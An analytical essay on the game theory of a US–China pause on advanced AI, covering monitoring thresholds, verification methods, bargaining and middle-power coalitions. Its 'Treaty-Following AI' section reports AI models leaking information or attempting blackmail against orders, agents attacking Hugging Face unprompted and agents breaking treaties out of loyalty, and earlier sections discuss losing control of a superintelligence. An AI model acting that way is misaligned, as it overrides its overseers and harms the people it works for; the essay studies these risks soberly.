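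Now suppose both governments think a lone breakout carries the same 40 per cent risk of catastrophe as a race. The breakout is then worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.8 = 2.2, and waiting is worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.4.

| | B pauses | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.4, 2.2 |
| A advances | 2.2, 0.4 | 1.0, 1.0 |

This is an assurance game, also called a trust dilemma or stag hunt. Neither country wants to cheat on a rival that complies, because complying yields 2.5 and cheating yields 2.2. But each prefers racing to pausing if it expects the other to cheat, so mistrust alone can start a race. If both pause or both advance, neither gains by changing course alone, so the game has two equilibria.

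The two tables differ only in what governments believe about catastrophe. If Gan's other figures stay the same, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game once governments believe that a lone breakout carries more than a 34 per cent risk of catastrophe.

### Why a race might defeat its own purpose

In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Katzke and Futerman (2024) reply in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual argument for racing to superintelligence in fact supports restraint. That argument assumes that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this.

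If both assumptions are true, the project threatens its rival's nuclear deterrent, and the rival has a reason to attack the data centres before the project succeeds. Secrecy might prevent an attack, but a project of that size would be hard to hide. The rival might also hold back if it expected to win, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety work.

A country that avoided war could still lose control of its AI system, which is assumed to be capable of defeating a great power's army. Katzke and Futerman think that a decisive lead would require extremely rapid progress, so methods for controlling the system might not keep up. Even if the United States won the race and its system obeyed, the few people in command of it could stage a coup and end the democracy that the country had raced to protect.

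For these reasons, they model the situation as an assurance game. In their illustrative payoffs, a government gets 10 if both sides show restraint, 2 if it cheats while its rival complies, 1 if both race, and 0 if it complies while its rival cheats. With these numbers, a government should pause if it thinks its rival has more than a one-in-nine chance of complying. They conclude that verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

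But that conclusion depends heavily on the numbers. In the assurance game built from Gan's figures, a government should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to comply. Inspections that reassured the first government might not reassure the second, even though neither wants to cheat on a rival that complies.

In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10 per cent risk of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. It considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control, so it goes ahead. By the same reasoning, it would stop if inspections convinced it that the chance of China building superintelligence was below 10 per cent.

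The argument is strong against anyone who wants a crash programme because they believe superintelligence would be decisive. It is weaker against a government that expects to gain gradually by using AI throughout its economy, since such a government has less reason to fear a sudden attack or a sudden loss of control. It doesn't apply to leaders who believe superintelligence would be decisive but think their own engineers can handle the danger.

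*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that some country might be reckless enough to proceed if it saw a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. But it argues that the evidence points to near-certain death, so leaders who understood it would comply out of fear for their own lives. It also proposes monitoring and, as a last resort, military force against those who don't understand. Katzke and Futerman expect much less need for enforcement, because they think a shared fear of the race might be enough.

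The disagreement is partly about leaders' beliefs, which inspectors can't change. A treaty that relies on fear of catastrophe would become less stable if a few years passed without an accident, or if one government became convinced it had solved the control problem.

### The odds a cheater needs

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, ask how likely a cheater would have to be to win before cheating made sense. They set the value of continued cooperation at 1 and the value of both defeat and catastrophe at 0. They also assume that once one side detects cheating, both race. Cheating first then doesn't pay as long as

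value of winning × (1 − risk of catastrophe) × chance of winning after cheating first < 1.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that winning might be worth 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement, and that an uncontrolled race might carry a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe. They base the risk loosely on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median estimate for an outcome as bad as extinction was at least 5 per cent. For cheating to be worthwhile, a state would need a chance of winning above 1/(1.5 × 0.9), or 74 per cent. Aarne and Petrie think quick detection could keep that chance closer to 50 per cent, because the other side would respond before the cheater had gained much of a lead.

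The result is sensitive to ambition. If winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to 56 per cent, and a government with only slightly better than even odds would be tempted. On the other hand, if winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe exceeds 1 − 1/1.5, or 33 per cent, cheating doesn't pay even for a government that is certain to win. (The paper prints this threshold as 1/1.5, which doesn't follow from its own condition.)

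The same condition shows which states would sign. A leading state with an 80 per cent chance of winning would refuse if it put the risk at 10 per cent, because its chance of winning is above the 74 per cent threshold for that risk. It would accept if it put the risk above about 17 per cent, or if the weaker side offered it better terms. Aarne and Petrie concede that most states would rather lose to other people than be destroyed by AI. If defeat is worth more than 0, racing is more attractive than their thresholds imply, and agreements are somewhat less stable.

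### The least monitoring that deters

Gan's model covers the harder case, the prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries want to cheat unless something stops them. The paper tests agreements such as Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under Plan A, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI had reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Each country would declare its computing power and let inspectors count its chips and audit its data centres.

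In the model, the leading country proposes a level of monitoring, *m*, which is the average number of findings a month that inspectors would make about a secret programme. If the follower refuses, both countries race and get a payoff of 1.0. If it accepts, each country gives up 27 × *m* of its payoff in advance and then secretly decides whether to comply.

If a country discovers cheating within its response window, it can restart its own programme, and both countries then get a payoff of 1.0. The threat to restart is credible because the country would get only 0.6 if it kept waiting.

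Suppose that the response window is *w* months long. If findings arrive at random, the chance that none arrives in time is e^(−*mw*). A cheater gets 3.2 if it escapes detection and 1.0 if it doesn't, while a country that complies gets 2.5. Leaving out the monitoring cost, which both pay either way, cheating is not worth it as long as

3.2 × e^(−*mw*) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−*mw*)) ≤ 2.5.

The chance of escaping detection must therefore be at most 1.5/2.2, or 68 per cent. Taking logarithms gives *mw* ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383, so monitoring must be at least 0.383/*w* to deter cheating.

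At the start of the pause, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, so inspectors have 12 months to discover a breakout and *m* must be at least 0.032. At that rate, inspectors would make only about one finding every 31 months and have a 32 per cent chance of discovering a breakout in time. That chance is enough to deter cheating because a cheater would gain only 0.7 if it escaped detection and would lose 1.5 if caught.

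Joint restraint is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race (2.5 − 1.0), so neither will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring. At a cost of 27 per unit, that buys at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056, findings a month. An agreement is therefore possible only if 0.383/*w* is no more than 0.056, which requires a response window *w* of at least 6.89 months.

A cautious government might find this kind of deterrence too weak. If its rival miscalculated and cheated anyway, the breakout would have a 68 per cent chance of succeeding. To cut that chance to 10 per cent with a 12-month window, inspectors would need to average 0.19 findings a month, more than three times as many as either country would pay for.

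### Why the window shrinks

In Gan's model, a follower six months behind the leader needs 12 months to catch up if the leader stops. Initially, 81 per cent of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, the spread of ideas from the leader. As the follower gets closer to the leader, it has less left to learn from it and has to rely on its own slower research.

During the pause, both countries keep installing chips, for instance to serve customers. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a secret programme launched after 24 months could use 16 times as much as one launched at the start. Because of diminishing returns, quadrupling the computing power only doubles the speed of research, so the follower's own research would start at four times the speed. Diffusion doesn't speed up in the same way, so the catch-up time falls by about half rather than three-quarters.

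| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Least monitoring that deters (findings a month) | Value of cooperation after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.638 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.491 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.699 |

A race has a value of 1.0, and cooperation is worth more than that at month 18 but less at month 24. The change comes at month 18.9, when the window reaches its critical length of 6.89 months. At that point neither country would pay for the monitoring that deterrence requires, even though neither has cheated and the gap between their AI systems is the same as on the first day.

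The cost of monitoring makes a large difference. If it halves, a window of 3.45 months is enough, and cooperation holds through month 31.8. The model stops applying then, without the agreement having failed, because Gan's pause is due to end after 36 months and a cheater could no longer catch up before the leader restarted. If the cost doubles, the countries need a window of 13.8 months and can't reach an agreement.

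Cooperation also ends earlier when governments are slow to respond. If a government needs one month to restart its programme after a finding, the last month of cooperation falls from month 18.9 to month 14.8. With a two-month delay, it falls to month 10.9. A national programme that had dismissed its researchers or dismantled its training clusters might well need longer.

Negotiators could write some remedies into a treaty. In Gan's model, cooperation would last only until month 10.9 if computing power doubled every three months instead of six, which suggests that limits on new chips would help. A complete freeze on computing power in the model would stop the window for cooperation from shrinking. MIRI's draft treaty would monitor chip factories and sales, but this doesn't by itself limit the number of new chips.

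The treaty could also require both countries to do the same amount of safety research. Gan estimates that this would make joint restraint safer and so more valuable, extending cooperation to month 25.5. Inspectors would have to verify the research too, but the benefit would remain even if monitoring cost up to 27 per cent more.

### How far to trust the dates

Gan presents these dates as illustrations rather than forecasts. He writes that no evidence guides the values given to survival and control. The other payoffs and the cost of monitoring are also assumptions. The figures for the follower's lag and catch-up time come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. The paper is a preprint. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to help derive the algebra and write the code, then checked the output himself.

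The 12-month window may be too generous. Scher and colleagues estimated only about six months for a pause by the United States alone. The two figures concern different stages of AI development, but a window that started at six months would already be shorter than the critical 6.89 months. The countries could then begin an agreement only if monitoring cost less than Gan assumes.

If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. China's efforts to obtain or make more chips would therefore make a later agreement harder, even if its AI systems came no closer to American ones. In the model, the leader's own window for cheating is also fixed at 12 months. If that window also shrank as computing power grew, cooperation could end at month 12.4.

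In the model, a breakout succeeds once the follower overtakes the paused leader. But a leader that restarted only after the full 36-month pause would still reach the final level of AI first, at month 39.6. The dates therefore apply only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a government could use it to disable its rival.

A very high risk of catastrophe can also weaken the threat to restart. If a lone breakout still carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe but a race carries more than about 53 per cent, a country that discovers cheating does better to keep waiting than to join the race. Its rival, knowing this, can cheat without setting off a race. When Gan puts the scenario's own risks into the model, including an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe in a race, no amount of monitoring deters a breakout at first. Cooperation becomes possible only from month 6.1, after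 safety research has made a race easier to survive, and ends at month 10.4.

Fear of catastrophe therefore supports an agreement most when people believe that a breakout is dangerous even if no other country responds. If they think the danger comes mainly from two countries racing, the country that cheats first may get away with it. Attacks on the cheater's data centres or sanctions might still deter cheating, but Gan's model doesn't include them.

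Even where monitoring works, a race remains an equilibrium, because if each country expects the other to cheat, both will advance their AI and the treaty will collapse. Monitoring effectively turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, where rivals can cooperate but each must still trust the other to do so.

Gan's game also covers only one round of decisions. Real governments deal with each other repeatedly, and each can withdraw something later if the other cheats now. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact of this kind, in which the weaker country gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can hold without outside enforcement, but when the reward for being first is high, it works only for some sizes of the gap between the two countries. On the other hand, Gan assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm, and in a real treaty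 one false alarm could restart the race.

### What inspectors could check in 2026

Gan's example requires a seemingly modest chance of detection, about one in three over a year. Whether inspectors could achieve it depends largely on what the treaty forbids. Katzke and Futerman think rivals could easily see the enormous data centres that a superintelligence project would need, using satellites and other methods that don't require permission. Their claim is convincing for a run like the one described earlier, with about 10²⁶ operations on 100,000 chips.

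MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations is much harder to check from a distance. A thousand chips of the same class could reach it in about 29 days while drawing little more than one megawatt, which an ordinary industrial building could supply. The same chips would need nearly eight years to reach 10²⁶. A stricter ceiling gives more protection against dangerous systems, but it is also easier to break in secret.

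No single method covers every way of cheating:

| Method | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and data on electricity use | Very large sites | Small clusters, and what any site is computing |
| Registers of chip production and sales | Where new AI chips go | Chips sold before the register began, and smuggled ones |
| Inspectors in data centres | Whether the declared chips are there, and whether their records make sense | Sites that nobody declared |
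| Guarantee processors attached to chips | What a chip has computed | Older chips, and chips that someone has tampered with |
| Spies and whistleblowers | Secret projects of any size | Projects whose staff stay loyal or afraid |

In 2026, governments can monitor each other with satellites and spies without permission. The United States can also track many advanced chips through its export licences. Inspections inside data centres need the host's consent, and the talks between Washington and Beijing have produced no publicly known arrangement for them.

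Guarantee processors are the least mature method. They are a proposed technology that would let a chip report on its own work in a way others can verify. Aarne and Petrie, who described them in a report commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, expect early versions to be improvised and probably not secure enough for rivals to rely on in the long term. To address suspicion of hidden flaws, each bloc could supply one of two guarantee processors, and the chip would lock if their outputs differed.

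An international body would also have to test finished chips. If it examined one chip in every thousand, it would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of a thousand doctored chips. That is about twice the chance required in Gan's example, provided the test happens early enough and detects the tampering. Testing would not catch doctored chips that nobody submitted.

A guarantee processor could block forbidden training as well as report on a chip's work. This would prevent many violations that inspectors could otherwise discover only afterwards. But a government that secretly bypassed the restriction would gain a larger lead, since its rival's chips would still be restricted. If the parties rely on reports alone, both can respond quickly to cheating, but both also have large stocks of unrestricted chips ready for a race.

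### When transparency threatens security

Gan treats expense as the only drawback of monitoring. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that the main drawback is usually the information monitoring gives away. It points out that a state can prove it isn't arming by letting its rival inspect, so fear of secret cheating can't fully explain why states sign so few arms control treaties. But an inspector who confirms that a military base has no forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack it.

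In one model of arms control, a deal has to meet two conditions. The monitoring side must have a good enough chance of detecting secret arming, and what it learns must not give it too large an advantage in a later conflict. More openness helps meet the first condition but can make the second harder to meet. If every arrangement that reveals enough to prove compliance also reveals enough to endanger the monitored state, no deal will hold, even though both sides would save money by disarming.

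Coe and Vaynman find a trade-off between verifying compliance and keeping states secure in three periods that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors after the Gulf War because it believed the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, and the great powers were most successful at limiting large warships, which spies could count. The Cold War superpowers mostly limited weapons they could monitor without entering each other's territory.

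A change to Gan's example shows how much this could matter for AI. If each country loses 0.3 in security by admitting inspectors, whether or not anyone cheats, each will accept a monitoring burden of at most 1.2 instead of 1.5. The critical window then rises from 6.89 to 8.6 months, and cooperation ends at about month 12. If the loss is more than about 0.64, the two countries can't reach an agreement even at the start.

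Researchers disagree about how large the loss would be. Katzke and Futerman expect it to be small, because a project to build superintelligence would look different from ordinary AI work and no country's economy would yet depend on superintelligence. They suggest keeping training clusters separate from the computers that run military AI, so that inspectors could visit the clusters without seeing the military systems.

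In the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) broadly agree that traditional arms control is a poor fit for AGI. In one chapter, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its military and civilian uses are often identical and spread throughout the economy. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognizable, for example through special hardware or digital watermarks.

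The two positions partly concern different rules. A rule about military uses of AI would require inspectors to look at what armies do with it, a situation Vaynman and Volpe consider hopeless for ordinary treaties. A limit on the computing power used for training would require much less, since inspectors could begin by checking the number of chips and the length of a training run. But they would eventually have to confirm that a large cluster was serving customers and not training a forbidden model, and those customers might include the host country's army. Housing training and customer service in separate buildings would make this easier, although companies could no longer move chips freely between the two.

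Inspections also show each state how advanced its rival is, which can make a race more or less dangerous. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models states that can sacrifice safety to improve their chances of winning. If the states learn that they are far apart, they compete less, because the leader will probably win anyway. If they learn that they are close, each has more reason to sacrifice safety. Races in which a small lead greatly increases the chance of winning are usually the most dangerous.

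This suggests that inspectors should confirm compliance without publishing detailed measurements of each country's best models, at least when the two countries are close. Sarah Kreps's chapter in the RAND collection gives a reason for revealing more. She thinks the greatest danger is a long period when governments can't tell how near their rivals are to AGI and may miscalculate. A country that feared an imminent breakout might attack over a rumour that an inspector could have disproved.

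Political change can also lead to agreements that had looked impossible. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that uncertainty after a change of leadership or social unrest sometimes leads rivals to limit their arms. States that had relied on informal understandings tend to choose light monitoring, whereas those that had expected deception take a calculated risk on intensive verification. If the United States and China followed the first pattern, their recent understandings on AI might lead to a treaty with too little monitoring to enforce a pause.

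### AI systems that refuse to break a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes a commitment that would require less inspection. Governments would use AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. These agents would obey instructions except when an action would violate a designated treaty. A state could then reassure its rivals by showing how its agents work, without opening everything they do to inspectors. The state would gain credibility by giving up some freedom, as companies do in Schelling's example of the "right" to be sued.

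The proposal responds to a problem that AI agents may create. An agent that is loyal to its government but indifferent to the law might break a treaty to help that government, without any official ordering it to. Other countries couldn't tell whether the government had intended the breach. Such an agent also has no career or conscience to make it refuse, and it is less likely than an employee to talk to a journalist. In experiments cited in the article, machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did. Governments that replace officials and researchers with AI agents may therefore also remove the whistleblowers that treaty inspectors rely on.

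Developers can't yet guarantee the obedience that the proposal needs. The article reports tests in which leading models leaked information or attempted blackmail after being directly ordered not to. OpenAI's agents also attacked Hugging Face without being told to. The proposal focuses on agents that states use and leaves private companies' agents for later, although companies would carry out most of the training that a treaty on advanced AI might forbid.

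A government could also show inspectors an agent that follows the treaty and secretly run another that doesn't. Its rivals would need to know which system was running on which chips, so they would still depend on guarantee processors or physical inspections. If they had that assurance, treaty-following agents could slow a breakout as well as keep diplomats honest. AI systems already do a growing share of AI research, and a government whose agents refused to work on a forbidden model would have to build it with human researchers alone, which would give the other side longer to respond.

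## Who gains bargaining power, and how smaller states could use it

Even if two rivals could hold each other to an agreement, they might fail to sign one because they can't settle its terms. For example, a pause could come with or without a promise that China may later buy better American chips. How well each side does depends largely on its outside option, which for the United States and China is usually to keep racing.

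### Splitting the gains

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a way to predict the deal that two rational bargainers would reach. The Nash bargaining solution is the deal that maximizes the product of their gains, with each gain measured from that side's outside option. Nash showed that only this rule meets four conditions:

- The two sides leave no possible gain unused.
- Sides in identical positions do equally well.
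- The units in which each side measures its gains make no difference.
- Ruling out a deal that they would not have chosen anyway changes nothing.

If the two sides can compensate each other without any loss of value, for instance with money or chips, each gets what it would have had without a deal plus half of the total gain from the deal.

Gan's payoff formulas show what this could mean for an AI pause. Gan doesn't work out how the two countries would bargain, so the following sums apply the formulas to a new question. Suppose that a race would leave the stronger side with 60 per cent of strategic control and the weaker side with 40 per cent, and that a pause would preserve those shares. All the other values stay as they were in Gan's main example:

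- Stronger side in a race: 0.6 × (1 + 0.6 × 4) − 0.8 = 1.24
- Stronger side under restraint: 0.9 × (1 + 0.6 × 4) − 0.2 = 2.86
- Weaker side in a race: 0.6 × (1 + 0.4 × 4) − 0.8 = 0.76
- Weaker side under restraint: 0.9 × (1 + 0.4 × 4) − 0.2 = 2.14

The stronger side gains 1.62 from restraint and the weaker side gains 1.38. The stronger side gains more because it has more to lose in a catastrophe. An equal split of the total gain of 3.00 gives each side 1.50, so the stronger side has to transfer 0.12 to the weaker. It still ends up with more, 2.74 against 2.26, because its outside option was better. The transfer is worth about as much to the weaker side as another 3 percentage points of control.

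Nash's rule assumes that both sides negotiate equally well. If the stronger side were more patient and could claim 60 per cent of the total gain, the weaker side would have to pay it 0.18.

A transfer can also benefit the side that makes it. In Gan's model, cooperation lasts until month 18.9 if a race would leave the two sides with equal control. With a 55 to 45 split it lasts until month 10.8, and with 60 to 40 until month 2.9, because a weaker side that gains less from the agreement has more reason to cheat. If the stronger side transferred the 0.12 for as long as both complied, cooperation would last until about month 11 under the same formulas.

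### When a threat stops working

The weaker side can bargain only if it would actually race after the talks failed or the other side cheated. In Gan's example, racing gives it a share of control, whose value is 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 times the size of the share. Racing also adds 0.6 to its costs, and because a second racer makes a catastrophe more likely, it lowers the value of survival by 0.2. These losses total 0.8, so racing is worthwhile only if the weaker side's share is above 0.8/2.4, or one third. Below that, the weaker side does better to wait while the other side advances, and the other side knows this.

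The table extends the calculation to cases where the weaker side is just above or just below the threshold. In each pair, the stronger side's payoff comes first.

| Weaker side's share of control | Without a deal | With an equal split of the gain | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Both race: 1.24, 0.76 | 2.74, 2.26 | Stronger side pays 0.12 |
| 34% | Both race: 1.38, 0.62 | 2.88, 2.12 | Stronger side pays 0.19 |
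| 32% | Only the stronger side advances: 3.20, 0.60 | 3.80, 1.20 | Weaker side pays 0.65 |

When the weaker side's share falls from 34 to 32 per cent, its result in the talks falls by more than 40 per cent, and it has to make concessions to secure restraint, where previously the other side would have made them. The drop is so sudden because the countries in Gan's model can only race or wait. A real government could also threaten sabotage, an embargo or nuclear escalation, so it would probably lose its bargaining power more gradually. But it is still plausible that a country loses bargaining power as it falls behind, which gives it a reason to negotiate early.

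### A lasting deal is worth fighting over

Long agreements are easier to enforce, because a government that cheats risks many years of future cooperation. They can also be harder to reach, as the political scientist James Fearon pointed out in 1998. If the terms will last for decades, each side has a reason to hold out for better ones, even when both would prefer almost any agreement to none.

Suppose that an agreement is worth 1.5 a year to each side, and that whichever side holds out longer gets terms worth another 0.2 a year. Each side loses 1.5 if the agreement is delayed by a year. If the agreement will last five years, the better terms are worth only 1.0 in total, so neither side gains by holding out for a year. If it will last 20 years, they are worth 4.0, and a government should hold out for a year if it sees more than a 37.5 per cent chance that the other side will then give in.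 Both governments may see such a chance and hold out, which would prolong the race.

This problem is particularly serious for a pause, which could freeze one country's lead. *US should not view AI devt through lens of 'hegemonic preservation'*, published by the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, warns that the language of arms control could be used to entrench existing gaps in technology. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) likewise expect China to reject any deal that would keep it permanently in second place. They want Washington to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual slowdown. In Nash's terms, the threat would worsen China's outside option, though it would worsen America's too if China retaliated.

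Negotiators could make the first terms temporary, as Intelsat's founders did. That lowers the stakes of the first negotiation, but each side then has less future cooperation to lose by cheating. A country that expects its position to improve will want to renegotiate early, and its rival will resist for the same reason.

### Whether Washington wants a two-year lead first

Mahmood (2026) reports in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, a column in a Pakistani newspaper, that US policymakers want to extend the American lead to as much as two years before they negotiate an AI agreement with China. Mahmood does not name any of these policymakers. The idea probably comes from Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who led US policy on AI and China in the Biden White House.

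Before the May 2026 summit, McGuire estimated in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that much tighter export controls could widen the US lead from eight months to 18 or 24. He argued that China would then be more willing to negotiate and more afraid to cheat. He developed the argument in September in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*. Mahmood's column repeats a sentence from that article almost word for word.

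Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a weaker claim in May, saying that the United States and China could have useful discussions because the United States was ahead (Avcioglu, *US can hold AI talks with China*, 2026). He didn't say how far ahead it had to be. By November he was preparing another round of talks, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two-year lead is therefore one analyst's recommendation, and no public statement shows that it is US policy.

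However, the talks don't prove that Washington would negotiate binding limits from its current position. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that the planned dialogue and alert channel include no enforcement or verification.

McGuire bases his case for waiting on history, arguing that rivals have limited strategically important weapons only when they were roughly equal or when one had concluded it could not win. His main example of the second situation is the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, under which the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. By then Mikhail Gorbachev had decided his country could not afford to continue the arms race. The example fits bargaining theory well, since the Soviet Union accepted worse terms when its outside option got worse.

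A larger American lead would have mixed effects on an AI agreement. It would give inspectors more time to detect a Chinese breakout. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which ideas spread from the leader to the follower lengthens the follower's initial catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. But if the lead also reduced the share of control that China expected from a race, China would have more reason to cheat. Once that expected share fell below a third, the United States would have little reason to restrain itself unless China compensated it.

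A two-year lead may also be out of reach. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not learn from American progress. Tighter chip controls might widen that gap. The article concludes that the United States could slow down without losing its lead. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, reaches a similar conclusion, partly because the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. If they are right, the United States has a better alternative to an agreement than a full race. It could slow down alone, so it would have less need to offer China concessions in return for its consent.

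### Why stable coalitions tend to be small

One way for other countries to influence this bargain is to act together. The economist Scott Barrett studied when a treaty among many countries can hold without a world government to enforce it. His work concerns the environment, but the same difficulty arises whenever one country's restraint benefits everyone.

In a simple version of his model, a coalition is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. In an example with 20 identical countries, each country that restrains its AI companies loses 7 units of benefit but gives every country, including itself, 2 units in added safety.

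No country restrains itself alone, since it would lose 7 to gain 2. Three countries acting together would each gain 6 and lose 7, so they wouldn't do it either. Four would each gain 8 and lose 7, leaving each 1 better off. If one of the four left, the other three would stop, and the one that left would lose its net gain of 1. A fifth country would get 5 × 2 − 7 = 3 by joining, but it gets 8 from the other four's restraint if it stays out. The coalition therefore stops at four members, although each of the 20 countries would be 33 better off if they all took part.

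A large coalition can be stable in this model, but mostly when it achieves little. If each country's restraint were worth only 0.4 to each of the others, it would take 18 members to make up for what each member gives up. Even if all 20 countries joined, each would gain only 1 overall.

One remedy is a participation threshold, a rule that a treaty takes effect only once enough countries have joined. With a threshold of 15, each of the first 15 countries knows that the treaty will fail without it. A country gets 15 × 2 − 7 = 23 if it joins and nothing if it refuses. Once the treaty is in force, a threat to dissolve it if a member leaves is less convincing, because the other 14 would still get 21 each by continuing.

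Trade measures can make staying out more expensive, as they did under the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals. Suppose that each member's restrictions cost every outsider 0.5. When the coalition has four members, an outsider loses only 2 and still prefers to stay out. With 11 members, it gets 22 − 5.5 = 16.5 outside and 24 − 7 = 17 inside, so it joins, and so does everyone after it. A threshold of 11 combined with trade measures would therefore bring in all 20 countries. (The example ignores what the restrictions cost the members, which may be too much for some of them to go through with it.)

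Advanced AI differs from this model because countries are far from identical. If 18 countries without frontier developers restrained themselves, the world would be hardly any safer. To make it safer, they have to change what the United States and China do, which requires having something those two countries want.

### Chips, machines and magnets

Several middle powers supply things that advanced AI requires. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips, South Korean companies make most of the high-speed memory that AI chips use, and Japanese companies dominate the supply of several chemicals needed for chipmaking.

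A supplier with no real competitor controls a chokepoint, a place in the supply chain where it can hold up everyone further along. Chokepoints are more powerful when demand grows quickly. If a country's computing power would otherwise double every six months, as Gan assumes, a year without new chips leaves it with a quarter of what it would have had. Holding back lithography machines would take much longer to have an effect, because existing factories would keep producing chips.

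Using a chokepoint would also be costly and risky. TSMC and ASML earn much of their income from the American chip industry, and Taiwan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence. ASML's machines contain American parts, so Washington could retaliate by withholding them. Export controls already keep the best lithography machines out of China, so a new embargo would mainly hold back the United States. Governments that wanted both superpowers to slow down would have to be sure that China didn't use the time to catch up.

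China also controls a chokepoint, the supply of rare earths. Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration* cites estimates that China accounts for about 60 per cent of the world's rare-earth mining, 90 per cent of rare-earth processing and 94 per cent of permanent magnet manufacturing. China has suspended its export controls on rare earths until 10 January 2027, but it can threaten to restore them. This gives it some leverage that doesn't depend on the quality of its AI, so it may do better in talks than its expected share of control would suggest.

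### Three strategies for middle powers

Proposals for middle powers differ in what they would use this leverage to obtain:

| Strategy | What middle powers would do | What they would get if it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition treaty | Accept limits themselves and penalize countries that refuse | A worldwide ban on superintelligence |
| Support in return for access | Supply and back the United States, with China as the alternative | Guaranteed use of the best models |
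| Pooled capability | Combine their computing power and researchers | A supplier of their own |

**A coalition treaty** would start without the superpowers. Under one published design, it would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of both the world's economic output and its population. Members would accept inspections and limits similar to those in MIRI's draft. They would restrict exports of AI hardware to non-members and imports of AI services from them. If a country continued dangerous research, all members would simultaneously impose the same penalties, from targeted sanctions up to complete economic isolation.

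The threshold works much like one in Barrett's model, since no member has to confront a superpower until the others are ready. The European Union and India together would roughly meet it. If India refused, as seems likely at present, the EU, Japan, Britain and Canada would have enough output but fall nearly a billion people short, about the combined population of Indonesia, Nigeria, Brazil and Bangladesh. Because the group would need their populations, countries that make no chips could ask for computing power or money in return for joining.

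The design's supporters hope that growing pressure would eventually persuade one superpower to join, which would leave the other isolated. They accept that the plan depends on timing. A government that believes superintelligence is close may put up with any temporary embargo if it expects to win everything afterwards. In that case, the design would let members treat the most dangerous research as an armed attack and claim a right to self-defence, though few countries would use that right against a nuclear power.

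**Trading support for access** requires less of the superpowers. In a newsletter essay, Forethought advises allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea to use America's need for help against China. They would supply chips and diplomatic support, host secure data centres and perhaps invest in AI companies. In return they would demand the same commercial terms as American companies get and comparable access for their armed forces.

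The essay argues that allies can insist on this only if they have a believable alternative, and that siding with China is the only one. They would have to be willing to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China if the United States cut them off. This fits Nash's theory, in which a better outside option brings better terms even if nobody uses it. But the alternative is weak if Beijing restricts foreign access to its best models, which it was considering in July 2026. Carrying out the threat would also strengthen China and probably make the race closer.

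A second difficulty is that the allies would deliver their chips first and depend on American promises later, when the United States might no longer need its allies. As safeguards, the essay suggests that allies could demand kill switches that would let them destroy American data centres if they lost access, and insist that a future superintelligence be built to refuse orders to attack or subjugate them.

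Neither safeguard looks easy to obtain. The essay concedes that the second might require the United States to irrevocably hand power to AI, which Americans might consider insane. It also predicts that allies will lose leverage as the United States pulls ahead, so it recommends that they start pressing for such terms now. Even if the bargain worked, it would mainly give allies access to AI, with little say over how fast or safely companies build it.

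**Pooled capability** would give middle powers their own fallback. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that together they can keep a meaningful choice between the United States and China. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* goes further, proposing that they build competitive frontier models. It notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China, and proposes inviting some of them to return home. It also predicts that keeping up with the leaders would take much more investment.

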